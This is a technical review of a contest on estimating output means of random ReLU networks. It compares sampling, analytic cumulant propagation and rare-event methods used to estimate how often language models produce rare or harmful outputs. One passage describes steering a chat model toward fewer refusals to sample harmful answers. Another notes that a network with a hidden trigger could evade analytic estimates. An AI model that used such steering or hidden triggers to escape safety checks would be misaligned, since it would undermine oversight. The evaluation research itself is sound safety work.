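*Structure-Aware Estimation for Random ReLU MLPs*, by Team SOX, uses a quick analytic pass to estimate the mean m and standard deviation s of the value entering each neuron. Neurons with m/s below −3 count as off, and those above 3 count as on. At these thresholds, a normally distributed value lands on the other side of zero 0.13% of the time. A small pilot sample then rechecks the borderline cases.

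The program removes the off neurons and runs mirrored Sobol points through the others up to layer 30. In the last two layers, it treats the on neurons as linear, so it can average their inputs first and multiply by the weights once, rather than once per sample. For the remaining neurons, it groups samples with similar numbers of active neurons to skip more zeros.

Routing works because the networks are deep. At layer 32 the output variance is only about 0.04, while the average squared mean is about 0.91. If the means are roughly normally distributed across neurons, 53% of the neurons should be more than three standard deviations from the kink. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* reports 57%. The same calculation gives about 40% after 16 layers on the wider Phase 2 networks and 17% after 8 layers in the warm-up, so routing should save less there. Team SOX warns that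 the method doesn't transfer easily to other architectures.

Their entry had an MSE of 2.18 × 10⁻⁷ and a score of 1.551 × 10⁻⁷, which is 4.2 times better than the plain reference. Mirrored Sobol points account for a factor of about 2, so the other factor of about 2 presumably comes from using less compute per sample. pranay212 combined the same routing with the orthogonal array described earlier. *My Approach Write-Up for the submission 327651* gives a score of 1.23 × 10⁻⁷ for this entry. The score is the MSE times the share of the budget used, which was about 79% here. The entry's 112,000 points would take 173% of the budget with ordinary forward passes, so routing and faster matrix multiplication together cut the compute per point by more than half.

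Routing doesn't improve the estimates for neurons that are always on. According to the census, Team SOX found that these neurons account for 74.4% of the squared error in the last layer. They pass all of their sampling error to the output, while neurons that are always off have none.

#### Dropping neurons that are rarely on

ely2sh measured what happens when routing removes too much. The program first runs 1,024 of its Kerdock directions through the full network and keeps every neuron that was on for more than one of them. In graded entries, this reduced compute by 8.3% and raised the MSE by only 0.07%. ely2sh then raised the threshold on ten networks, always using all 65,536 directions for the final estimate.

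| Threshold, out of 1,024 pilot inputs | Average width kept | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 214.7 to 204.6 | 2.2–2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16 | 199.3 | 4.67 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 32 | 192.4 | 1.89 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64 | 184.3 | 1.30 × 10⁻⁵ |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 16 removes only another 7% of the width but doubles the error. At 64, the error is 58 times as large.

Dropping a neuron replaces its small positive mean with zero, which biases the estimate. For a normal value with standard deviation s, that mean is about 0.006·s if the neuron is on for one input in 64, and about 0.027·s if it is on for one in 16. Dropping the neuron in the second case therefore gives a squared error about 24 times as large, and the program repeats this error in every layer. Adding the missing means back as constants, as Team Puffi and Bulzan do, should remove much of the bias.

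Tests on development networks can also overstate the benefit of a slightly higher threshold. With a different pruning rule, kaileh57 found that small increases helped on the development networks but did worse on new ones. A larger increase saved 2.3% of the arithmetic but raised the MSE by 13.3%, according to the census.

### Repairing the samples during the forward pass

Another way to use an analytic estimate is to adjust the sampled activations before they continue through the network. Bulzan did this with the full Kerdock set in submission 327801. The census describes the steps:

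1. At layer 1, the program shifts and scales each neuron's sampled values to match the exact mean and spread.
2. At layer 2, it closes 8.75% of the gap between the sampled and analytic means, and 11.25% of the gap in spread.
3. At layer 4, it makes a small correction to the shape of the distribution.
4. Just before the last ReLU, it moves the sampled means 1.9% of the way to the analytic ones. Because this happens before the ReLU, some samples can cross the kink.

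The size of each adjustment depends on how far the analytic value can be trusted. The last adjustment, together with a single scale factor for all outputs, lowered the MSE by 1.367%. This is about the most that the averaging formula predicts, since the best weight of 1.9% reduces the error by 1.9%. The complete entry had an MSE of 2.21 × 10⁻⁷ and a score of 1.143 × 10⁻⁷. The two earlier Kerdock entries had MSEs of about 2.42 × 10⁻⁷, so all the repairs together probably reduced the MSE by at most 10%.

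Moving the sampled means slightly towards the analytic ones does harm if a program repeats it at every layer. radiant-allomancer tried this after each ReLU. A 20% adjustment gave an MSE of 7.26 × 10⁻⁵ and a 5% adjustment gave 3.12 × 10⁻⁵, four to nine times the error without adjustment. hyojun_kwon found that an error in the means passes from layer to layer at about the same size, so the adjustments compound. After 31 layers at 5% per layer, only 0.95³¹, or 20%, of the original difference from the analytic means remains. At 20% per layer almost none remains, and the MSE is close to that of covariance propagation alone.

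Even exact information can increase the error if using it disturbs a good point set. When ely2sh transformed the first-layer activations to match their exact means and covariances, the MSE of the Kerdock set rose by a factor of 2.65. Correcting only the means, by adding a constant to each neuron, reduced the error slightly. ely2sh attributes the increase to the full transformation moving samples across kinks in later layers. The transformation probably also disrupts the even spacing that made the directions useful.

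### Fitting corrections on the path they will follow

Several entrants tried to learn an analytic estimate's errors from other networks and subtract them. Their success depended mostly on how they fitted the correction.

Henry first looked at why covariance propagation is inaccurate after 32 layers. A single step from the true mean and covariance has an MSE of 1.16 × 10⁻⁶ at the last layer, but propagating through all 32 layers gives 6.0 × 10⁻⁵. Resetting the means to their true values at every layer reduced the final MSE to 1.64 × 10⁻⁶. Resetting the covariances instead raised it to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. The errors in the covariances partly cancel those in the means, so correcting only the covariances removes the cancellation.

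A correction that is accurate for a single step can fail for the same reason. Using the true skewness and kurtosis, Henry reduced the error that one step adds to the means from 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. But applying these corrections throughout the network increased the final MSE from 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁻⁵. trim_qewas had a similar result, according to the census. A model predicted 84% of the variance of the per-step error in the standard deviations, but the best amount of the predicted error to subtract was zero.

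Henry solved this by fitting the corrections in order, starting from the first layer. To fit layer 10, for example, the program runs the analytic calculation on the training networks with the corrections for layers 1 to 9 already in place, then finds the coefficients that bring the resulting moments closest to the true ones. Each correction is therefore fitted to the errors that will actually reach its layer, including the ones that cancel. The idea comes from DAgger, a method for training a system to imitate an expert in the situations that the system's own actions lead to.

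The corrections have 16 coefficients per layer, fitted on 40 networks, and use skewness and related statistics from 4,096 samples of the given network. On 56 networks not used in the design, the MSE fell from 7.55 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.13 × 10⁻⁶, a factor of 9.3. Henry's forum post *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* describes a later experiment in which fitting all layers at once diverged within two rounds, while fitting them in order remained stable.

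This is a large improvement for an analytic estimate but a small one over sampling. Averaging the outputs of 4,096 plain samples would give an MSE of about 9.9 × 10⁻⁶, and the program already runs that many to get its statistics. The graded entry's MSE was somewhat better, at 5.89 × 10⁻⁶, but its score after regrading was only 1.77 × 10⁻⁶.

About half of the remaining error comes from noise in those statistics. Henry tried to reduce the noise by shrinking the noisiest values, which removed 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ of variance from the final estimate but added 6.6 × 10⁻⁶ of squared bias, about 16 times as much. A consistent bias builds up across layers instead of partly cancelling as random errors do. Even after refitting the coefficients on the shrunken values, the MSE was 22% higher than with the original values.

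The correction must also be trained on data as noisy as the data it will be applied to. radiant-allomancer fitted a last-layer correction using nearly noise-free statistics from long sampling runs. It removed 60% of the bias in that setting, but in the entry itself, which used about 5,500 samples, it raised the MSE from 6.12 × 10⁻⁶ to 9.08 × 10⁻⁶. Fitting the same kind of correction on noisy statistics lowered the MSE to 4.99 × 10⁻⁶, because the regression then gave less weight to unreliable statistics.

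This last example shows that a correction applied only at the end can work. It has no later layers to disturb, but it has to predict errors that have built up over the whole network. The census reports that the entrant pscamillo found that the predictable part of the error shrank by a factor of e about every five layers and was undetectable by the last layer. Models for correcting individual neurons at that layer mostly failed on new networks.

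An error that all the networks share did carry over. pscamillo found that multiplying the output of covariance propagation by 0.992 reduces its MSE about threefold. The size of this reduction makes sense because means that are 0.8% too large, with an average square of 0.91, contribute about 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ to an MSE of 8.4 × 10⁻⁵. Bulzan independently fitted almost the same factor, 0.993. Nobody has yet derived the factor from the propagation formulas.

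## Rare events: importance sampling against analytic estimates

The output means in earlier sections were mostly close to 1, so a few thousand samples could estimate them to within 1%. The catastrophe detector in ARC's example almost always outputs 0 and very rarely outputs 1. Its mean output is the probability p that it outputs 1, and plain sampling is very bad at estimating small probabilities.

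### Why plain sampling fails

Plain sampling estimates p by the fraction of N inputs that cause the event. An output of 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), so the typical error relative to p is

√((1 − p)/(N·p)) ≈ 1/√(N·p).

Reducing the relative error to 10% therefore takes about 100/p samples, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million event. With N samples and p below 1/N, the relative error is above 100%, so always guessing zero gives a smaller error. For example, with 10,000 samples and p = 10⁻⁶, about 99% of runs return zero. The rest return at least 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times too high.

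The better samplers from earlier sections hardly help with rare events. If x and −x never both cause the event, antithetic pairs give a gain of only about 1 + p. Evenly spread points mainly remove the variance from low polynomial degrees, which is a small part of the total for a rare event. When the event is a standard normal number exceeding 5, degrees 1 to 5 account for just 2% of the variance.

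### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, the proposal, that makes the event common, and then corrects for the change. Let π(x) be the density of the original inputs, q(x) the density of the proposal, and A the set of inputs that cause the event. Then

p = ∫ π(x) dx = ∫ [π(x)/q(x)]·q(x) dx, with both integrals over A.

The sampler draws N inputs from q, gives each one in A the weight π(x)/q(x), gives the others zero, and averages. The estimate is unbiased if q is positive wherever π is positive in A. Its variance is

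(1/N)·(∫ π(x)²/q(x) dx − p²), again over A.

The best proposal is the original distribution restricted to the event, q(x) = π(x)/p on A and zero elsewhere. Every weight then equals p, so the variance is zero. We cannot use it directly because computing the weights requires p, but a good proposal should come close to it.

A proposal that is much smaller than π on part of A rarely produces inputs there, and the few it does produce have very large weights. The variance can even be infinite. One safeguard is to draw a fraction α of the inputs from π itself. No weight can then exceed 1/α, so the variance is at most about 1/α times that of plain sampling.

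### A normal tail

The probability that a standard normal number exceeds 5 is 2.87 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose that the proposal is a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1. The weight of a sample x above 5 is exp(θ²/2 − θx), and the integral in the variance formula is exp(θ²)·(1 − Φ(5 + θ)), which gives these sample counts:

| Mean of proposal | Samples for 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 350 million |
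| 2 | 85,000 |
| 5 | 570 |
| 8 | 46,000 |
| 10 | 120 million |
| 11 | 28 billion |

Moving the mean to the threshold cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of about 600,000, but moving it to 11 makes importance sampling 79 times worse than plain sampling. The failure at 11 is also hard to notice. Almost all of the event's probability lies between 5 and 6, where a proposal centred on 11 almost never draws a sample. A typical run of 1,000 samples therefore has none in that range, and its estimate is on average about 290 times too low.

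Errors in the proposal multiply across dimensions. If the proposal increases the standard deviation of each of 256 independent normal inputs by 10%, the mean squared weight over the whole space is 50, and a 20% increase raises it to 280,000. A proposal for a network therefore has to change only the few directions that matter. The event may also have several separate causes, and a proposal aimed at one of them will usually miss the rest.

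### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, avoid importance sampling because it scales poorly with dimension. They use multilevel splitting, a method from 1951 that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It needs a score s(x) that is zero or more when the event happens and negative otherwise. For an image classifier, for example, the score can be the margin by which a wrong label beats the right one. With increasing levels L₁, L₂, … that end at zero,

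p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × …

The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N inputs from the original distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that a fixed fraction of the inputs, say 10%, score above it.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until there are N inputs again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level. The acceptance rule (Metropolis–Hastings) preserves the original distribution above the level.
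5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the fractions.

Splitting would need seven levels for the normal tail above. If the samples at each level were independent, reaching a relative error of 10% would take about 5,600 samples per level, or 40,000 in all. That is 70 times as many as the best proposal in the table needs, but splitting doesn't require knowing in advance where the event lies. The random steps add to the compute, since each usually takes a forward pass.

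Splitting depends on a score that rises gradually towards the event. It could work well on ARC's three-condition detector if the score measured progress towards each condition. The detector's yes-or-no output alone would not be enough, because it has no intermediate values. If the event is impossible, the algorithm may never stop, so Webb and colleagues end the run and report zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum.

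### ARC's threshold experiment

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on small probabilities, using random networks 256 wide with four hidden layers. The first three layers use ReLU. In the fourth, each neuron outputs 1 if its input z exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its mean output is the probability that z exceeds 3. According to the wide-network function κ, z has a standard deviation of about 0.89 within a neuron, and its mean varies between neurons with a standard deviation of about 1.1. If z were exactly normal, the probability would be 4 × 10⁻⁴ for a neuron where z has mean 0, and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for one where z has mean −1.1.

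The experiment compared third-order cumulant propagation (K = 3) with 5,695 plain samples, which take a similar number of FLOPs. It used 205 random seeds and grouped the results by true probability, with each group spanning a factor of 10. The error measure was the root mean squared error divided by the root mean squared probability.

Here 1/N is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. At probabilities 100 times lower, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30%. Plain sampling has a relative error of about 1,000% there and would need 6.3 million samples to reach 30%, or 1,100 times the compute. (On the ordinary means of networks this size, ARC's best algorithms have an advantage of around 10 to 100 times.) Cumulant propagation was more accurate than every baseline down to probabilities of around 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times below 1/N. At low enough probabilities, no method did much better than guessing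 zero.

The paper has three baselines besides plain sampling:

- Gaussian extrapolation estimates the mean and variance of z from samples and calculates the probability that a normal variable exceeds 3.
- Cumulant extrapolation also estimates the third cumulant from samples, then applies the last step of cumulant propagation.
- The third baseline always returns zero.

For probabilities below 1/N, cumulant extrapolation came second, followed by Gaussian extrapolation, an estimate of zero, and plain sampling. Replacing the sampled mean and variance in Gaussian extrapolation with propagated ones made little difference, so most of that method's error comes from treating z as normal. A standard correction for skewness g adds (g/6)·(t² − 1)·φ(t) to the probability of exceeding t standard deviations. At t = 4.6, a skewness of only 0.05 raises the probability by 80%. Third cumulants therefore matter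 much more here than for an ordinary mean, and further into the tail, the higher cumulants that K = 3 omits also matter.

The experiment shows that cumulant propagation beats plain sampling and two ways of extrapolating from plain samples. It does not compare cumulant propagation with importance sampling or splitting, the standard sampling methods for rare events.

### Importance sampling on small transformers

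ARC had made such a comparison two years earlier, on trained networks and without cumulant propagation. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Hilton, 2024) used transformers with one, two and four layers. (A different Wu, Wilson Wu, led the 2026 paper.) The inputs were random strings of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads, with each token drawn independently. The eight input distributions included hexadecimal characters, English words and Python code. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next.

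For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, to measure the true probabilities. They then tested up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method was limited to roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls, too few for most of these events to appear even once under plain sampling.

Both importance samplers favour inputs that raise the target token's logit, the score the model gives it. ITGIS (independent token gradient importance sampling) changes the token probabilities at each position separately, multiplying each by exp(s/T), where s is the token's average linear effect on the logit, estimated from gradients, and T is a temperature that controls the strength of the change. MHIS (Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling) multiplies the probability of the whole input by exp(logit/T), so it can also favour combinations of tokens. It samples from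 this distribution with a random walk that replaces one token at a time. Wu and Hilton tuned T on more common tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³.

The other two methods, called activation extrapolation, use ordinary samples. Gaussian logit difference (GLD) fits a roughly normal tail to the gap between the target logit and the highest one. Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation vector into a part along one important direction and a remainder. It then treats the two parts as independent and combines each part along that direction with every remainder, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

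The table gives the average of the loss p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. Lower is better. The constant is the best single guess for all tokens in a distribution and serves as a proxy for plain sampling.

| Layers | Constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
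| 4 | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both importance samplers beat both extrapolation methods at every size. MHIS overtakes ITGIS in the larger models, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. But none of the methods is accurate. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate 11 times too high or 3.8 times too low. With many more samples, QLD improved but levelled off before matching the importance samplers, so its independence assumption leaves a bias that more sampling can't remove.

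### A later test that reverses the ranking

The importance samplers often found no input that caused the event, so they returned an estimate of zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore passed every method's estimates through a fitted curve, a·xᶜ + b, before scoring them. They fitted the curve using the true probabilities of the other tokens, which would be unavailable in practice.

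*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this fit, using a loss that stays finite at zero. It also added GA-AMLS, a form of multilevel splitting that works on the model's final activations instead of its input text. GA-AMLS fits a heavy-tailed distribution to ordinary activations, draws 2,000 samples from it, and moves them towards the region where the target token scores highest. The table gives average losses for the version of the loss that penalizes over- and underestimates about equally. An error of a factor of 10 gives a loss of about 3.

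| Layers | MHIS | ITGIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |

Both importance samplers now perform clearly worse than QLD. Part of the change comes from Parulekar and Liu's fix to a bug in QLD. The gap also depends on the penalty for returning zero, which is about 30 at a true probability of 10⁻⁹ and 3,400 at 10⁻⁵ with their settings. A gentler penalty sharply reduces the importance samplers' losses.

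GA-AMLS's lead is less secure. The method used 800 to 1,000 times as many FLOPs per token as QLD, and tens of times as many as the importance samplers. QLD beats it when the loss penalizes underestimates more, because QLD tends to overestimate. The reference values are also noisy. At p = 10⁻⁹, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four events, which gives a relative error of 48%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest observed events, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD at every model size under the equal-penalty loss.

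The distribution that GA-AMLS fits also biases its estimates. In a small test on hexadecimal inputs, the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low for 8% of tokens, and for 92% when a normal distribution replaced the heavy-tailed one. As in ARC's threshold experiment, a small error in the shape of the distribution becomes a large error in the tail.

Importance sampling can work well with a better proposal. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a chat model gives a harmful answer to a fixed question, so only the answer is random. Their proposal is the same model with a vector added to its activations to make it less likely to refuse. They mix its predictions with those of the original model to limit the importance weights, and tune the strength of the vector and of the mixing on a tenth of the questions.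 On models with one billion parameters or more, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to match its results, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

### Estimates that need no failing input

Wu and Hilton prefer to work on activation extrapolation even though importance sampling did better in their own test. One reason is that importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, which may be infeasible. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function with 256-bit outputs. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives that output a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

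Another argument for analytic estimates is that they could provide a new training method. A developer could make a dangerous event rarer by training the model to lower the event's estimated probability. With importance sampling, this means finding inputs that cause the event and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training, an existing method. An analytic estimate would not require finding such inputs.

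Such an estimate rests on an assumption that is hard to check when nobody has found a failing input. Treating a hash as random is reasonable, but a network with a hidden trigger could look just as random and still behave very differently on a few inputs. ARC's threshold experiment doesn't test this case, because a random network has no built-in trigger.

### How strong the sampling baseline must be

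Together, the two ARC studies show that beating plain sampling on rare events, even a thousandfold, is little evidence that a method would beat better samplers. When an event's probability is below 1/N, plain sampling does worse than even a program that always returns zero. Wu and Hilton's fairly simple importance samplers got useful information about events that plain sampling would almost never have produced with the same amount of compute. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* says that more advanced samplers might have done better, but that the researchers didn't try them because they were more interested in activation extrapolation.

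A convincing baseline would therefore include both a tuned importance sampler and multilevel splitting. Its compute total would include tuning, and scores would be based on the raw estimates, since Parulekar and Liu's results show how much error a fit to the true values can hide.

A rough calculation suggests how such a test might turn out on ARC's random networks. If a neuron's event depended on a single known direction of the input, as in the normal example, importance sampling with 5,695 samples would have a relative error of about 3% at 4.6 standard deviations, where p is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. That is far below the 30% limit reported for cumulant propagation, though the error would be higher in a real network, which is not linear. But importance sampling needs a separate proposal for each neuron, while cumulant propagation estimates all 256 probabilities at once. Dividing the 5,695 samples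 among 256 neurons would leave 22 for each and raise the relative error to about 50%. Cumulant propagation could therefore be more accurate when all the outputs matter, and importance sampling when only one does, as with a catastrophe detector.

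## Which approach wins at which width, depth and budget

For ordinary output means, ARC has a theorem and measurements on fairly shallow networks, and the contest adds results for two other combinations of width and depth. Together, these show that sampling does better on deep, narrow networks and analytic estimates do better on wide, shallow ones.

### ARC's theorem

Wu and colleagues proved that cumulant propagation beats plain sampling at any fixed depth once the network is wide enough. To reach an MSE of order ε² at width n, plain sampling takes time of order n²/ε², while the best version of cumulant propagation takes time of order n/ε².

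The theorem requires ε² to be of order 1/n² or smaller. It also assumes polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe the proof can be extended.

The factor of n comes from comparing the powers of n in the two methods' operation counts. Tracking cumulants up to order K leaves an MSE of order 1/nᴷ. For K of 3 or more, ARC's factorized version, which stores the largest tensor of cumulants as a product of smaller ones, takes about nᴷ operations. Plain sampling needs nᴷ inputs for the same MSE, or nᴷ⁺² operations, so the gap is n² at exactly these accuracies. For a slightly stricter target, cumulant propagation must track the next order, which takes n times as many operations, while sampling needs only a few more inputs. The gap then shrinks to n, which is what the theorem guarantees. Without the factorization, cumulant propagation takes n times as many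 operations, and the guarantee is only that it matches plain sampling.

The error falls as 1/nᴷ only because of two adjustments to the algorithm. The first is to treat variances and similar terms separately. The covariance of two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n, so the algorithm can cut off a power series in it after a few terms. A neuron's variance doesn't shrink with width, so the same cut-off would leave an error that doesn't shrink either. The second adjustment, used when K is odd, is to track one extra number that summarizes the cumulants of order K + 1. When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the MSE stopped falling with width.

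### Tests at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks up to 256 wide with 2 to 12 hidden layers, using five random seeds for each shape. At width 256, the factorized algorithms were about 1,000 times as efficient as plain sampling with 2 hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient with 4. With 8 hidden layers, cumulant propagation did worse than plain sampling once K reached 4. Results for GELU and tanh networks were similar.

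The only stronger sampler in these tests was scrambled Sobol points, which had a gain of 1 to 10 over plain sampling. That range includes the gains of about 2 that contest entrants later measured at 32 layers. Larger gains make sense in shallow networks, where more of the output variance is linear or quadratic in the inputs. ARC did not test Kerdock directions, control variates or routing. A sampler seven times as efficient as plain sampling would remove most of a tenfold lead but make little difference to a thousandfold one.

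Depth hurts cumulant propagation in two ways. The conjectured error relative to the output variance grows as (L/n)ᴷ, and the measured errors roughly followed Lᴷ in deep networks. The factorized algorithm's compute also grows as L², because each layer adds new terms that all later layers must carry. At K = 3, its leading operation count is 30n³L². Plain sampling needs about (n/L)³ inputs to match the error, at 2L·n² FLOPs each. Dividing one by the other gives

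compute of plain sampling / compute of cumulant propagation ≈ n² / (15·L⁴),

up to a constant factor. Doubling the width therefore quadruples the advantage of third-order propagation, while doubling the depth divides it by 16. For covariance propagation (K = 2), the same calculation gives an advantage proportional to n/L². In both cases, the depth at which sampling catches up grows only as the square root of the width.

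### Phase 1: 256 wide and 32 deep

Increasing the depth from 4 layers to 32 at the same width divides the third-order advantage by 4,096, enough to turn a hundredfold lead into a large deficit. The organisers acknowledged that variations of sampling did best in Phase 1.

*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* presents an analytic entry alongside the team's Kerdock one. It starts from third-order propagation and, at each layer, approximates the fourth cumulants using a few ways in which the covariance matrix can respond to a change. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, the analytic entry's MSE on 30 networks was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order algorithm and 48% lower than that of the fourth-order one, which would take over a hundred times the budget. The errors of ARC's algorithms grew with depth to the power 2.69 at K = 3 and 4.13 at K = 4, close to the conjectured 3 and 4, while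 the exponent for Team Puffi's analytic entry was 2.21. That entry still had about eight times the MSE of Kerdock directions.

keenanpepper, in *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*, describes an analytic estimate trained on 500,000 random networks. It carries means, second moments and a compact substitute for the third cumulants from layer to layer. Training reduced the error of the underlying analytic method by a factor of 4.8. While preparing the write-up, keenanpepper found that one learned component used 61% of the compute and had almost no effect on the predictions. Removing it would have improved the score from 1.95 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.50 × 10⁻⁶.

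The table compares these entries with the best documented samplers and hybrids. The last column divides the plain sampling score by the entry's score, so a value above 1 means the entry did better than plain sampling.

| Entry | Approach | MSE | Score | Improvement over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's reference | Plain sampling | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| Kiraz | Lattice | 1.06 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 |
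| skye_nygaard | Kerdock directions | 2.42 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 |
| Team SOX | Sobol points, routing | 2.18 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.2 |
| pranay212 | Orthogonal array, routing | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.23 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 |
| kaileh57 | Kerdock directions, pruning | 2.09 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.69 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.7 |
| Team Puffi | Kerdock directions, control variate | 1.89 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 |
| Liston | Whitened pairs, control variate | 1.22 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.9 |
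| trim_qewas | Average of analytic and sampled | 1.81 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 |
| Team Puffi | Analytic | 2.66 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.39 |
| Henry | Analytic, with sampled statistics | 5.89 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.77 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.37 |
| keenanpepper | Analytic, learned | 1.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.95 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.33 |

The best analytic score is 2.6 times worse than plain sampling and 18 times worse than Team Puffi's Kerdock entry, the best overall. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports a similar gap between the two kinds of estimator, with its sampler scoring 23 times better than its analytic estimator. Team Puffi's entry scores seven times better than plain sampling. Its estimate is about 3.2 times as accurate as one from the same number of plain samples, and the remaining factor of 2.2 comes from using less compute per input.

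These comparisons cover only entrants who published their methods. *A technique census of Phase 1* notes that amalgonim scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than amalgonim's own, nearly all undocumented. Public scores can also be misleading. Liston disclosed that a better-scoring entry, at 8.62 × 10⁻⁸, relied on a bug that left additions uncounted, and did not select it for the final evaluation. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out a submission that used the same number of FLOPs on every private network but varying numbers on the public ones.

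For this reason, the organisers planned to rank the final entries on new networks. Winners were due on 15 November 2026, according to a participant's post under AIcrowd's Phase 2 announcement. Web searches in early December found no final standings or winning write-ups for either round, so the scores here come from the public leaderboards.

After the final public rescore, ednacob's entry led Phase 1 with a score of 1.845 × 10⁻⁸, which is 35 times better than plain sampling and 4.9 times better than the best documented entry. It used about 51% of the budget, and its author had not published the method. The rescore removed two entries with better scores, 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹.

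### What perfect moments would add

Oracle tests show how much analytic estimates could improve at this shape. When keenanpepper supplied the true means and covariances at every layer, the MSE fell from 1.50 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.1 × 10⁻⁷. At a tenth of the budget, this would give a score of 8.1 × 10⁻⁸, slightly better than Team Puffi's Kerdock entry. In the same kind of test, trim_qewas estimated a score of 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ for an analytic estimate averaged with a small sample.

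The remaining error comes mostly from treating the values that enter each ReLU as normal. When trim_qewas also supplied each neuron's true skewness and kurtosis, the score fell to 8.2 × 10⁻⁹ in one test and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ in another. These higher moments help only if the means and covariances are already accurate:

| Change to trim_qewas's estimate | Improvement in score |
|---|---|
| Means and covariances ten times as accurate | 2.30 |
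| True skewness and kurtosis only | 1.002 |
| Both | 7.75 |

keenanpepper concludes that further research on analytic estimates at this shape is worth only about a factor of two. That is reasonable for methods limited to means and covariances, but trim_qewas's results leave room for a 6- to 11-fold improvement on the best documented score. Reaching it would be hard, because the accurate moments have to be deep in the network. Supplying true means and covariances after the first layer didn't improve the score, while supplying them after layer 24 improved it by a factor of 3.7.

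trim_qewas also concluded that no moment-based method could reach the top of the leaderboard. The leading score at the time was 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, apparently from one of the entries that the rescore removed. Both oracle scores are better than ednacob's, so they no longer rule out a moment-based winner.

### Where the two methods break even

keenanpepper asked whether analytic estimates lose at 256 × 32 because of the width, the depth or the ratio between them. Henry answered in a reply to keenanpepper by comparing covariance propagation with plain sampling at 35 shapes. Covariance propagation takes about as much compute as 2n samples, so the sampler had 128 inputs at width 64 and 2,048 at width 1,024. The table gives the MSE of covariance propagation divided by that of sampling, using medians over networks. Values below 1 favour covariance propagation.

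| Depth | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 | Width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 24 | 2.70 | 1.20 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 3.24 | 2.68 | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| 48 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 0.78 |

The two methods break even between 16 and 24 layers at width 64, at about 32 layers at width 256, and beyond 48 layers at width 1,024. The break-even depth therefore grows roughly as the square root of the width, as calculated above. At 8 layers, the ratio halves with each doubling of the width, as the formula predicts. The ratios in the deepest rows are noisier. At width 256 and 32 layers, for example, the ratio is 1.04, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 1.38.

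Sampling catches up with covariance propagation as networks get deeper, because outputs vary less from input to input and each sample becomes more informative. This happens even though the raw error of covariance propagation stops growing. At width 256, that error was between 7.3 and 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ at 24, 32 and 48 layers.

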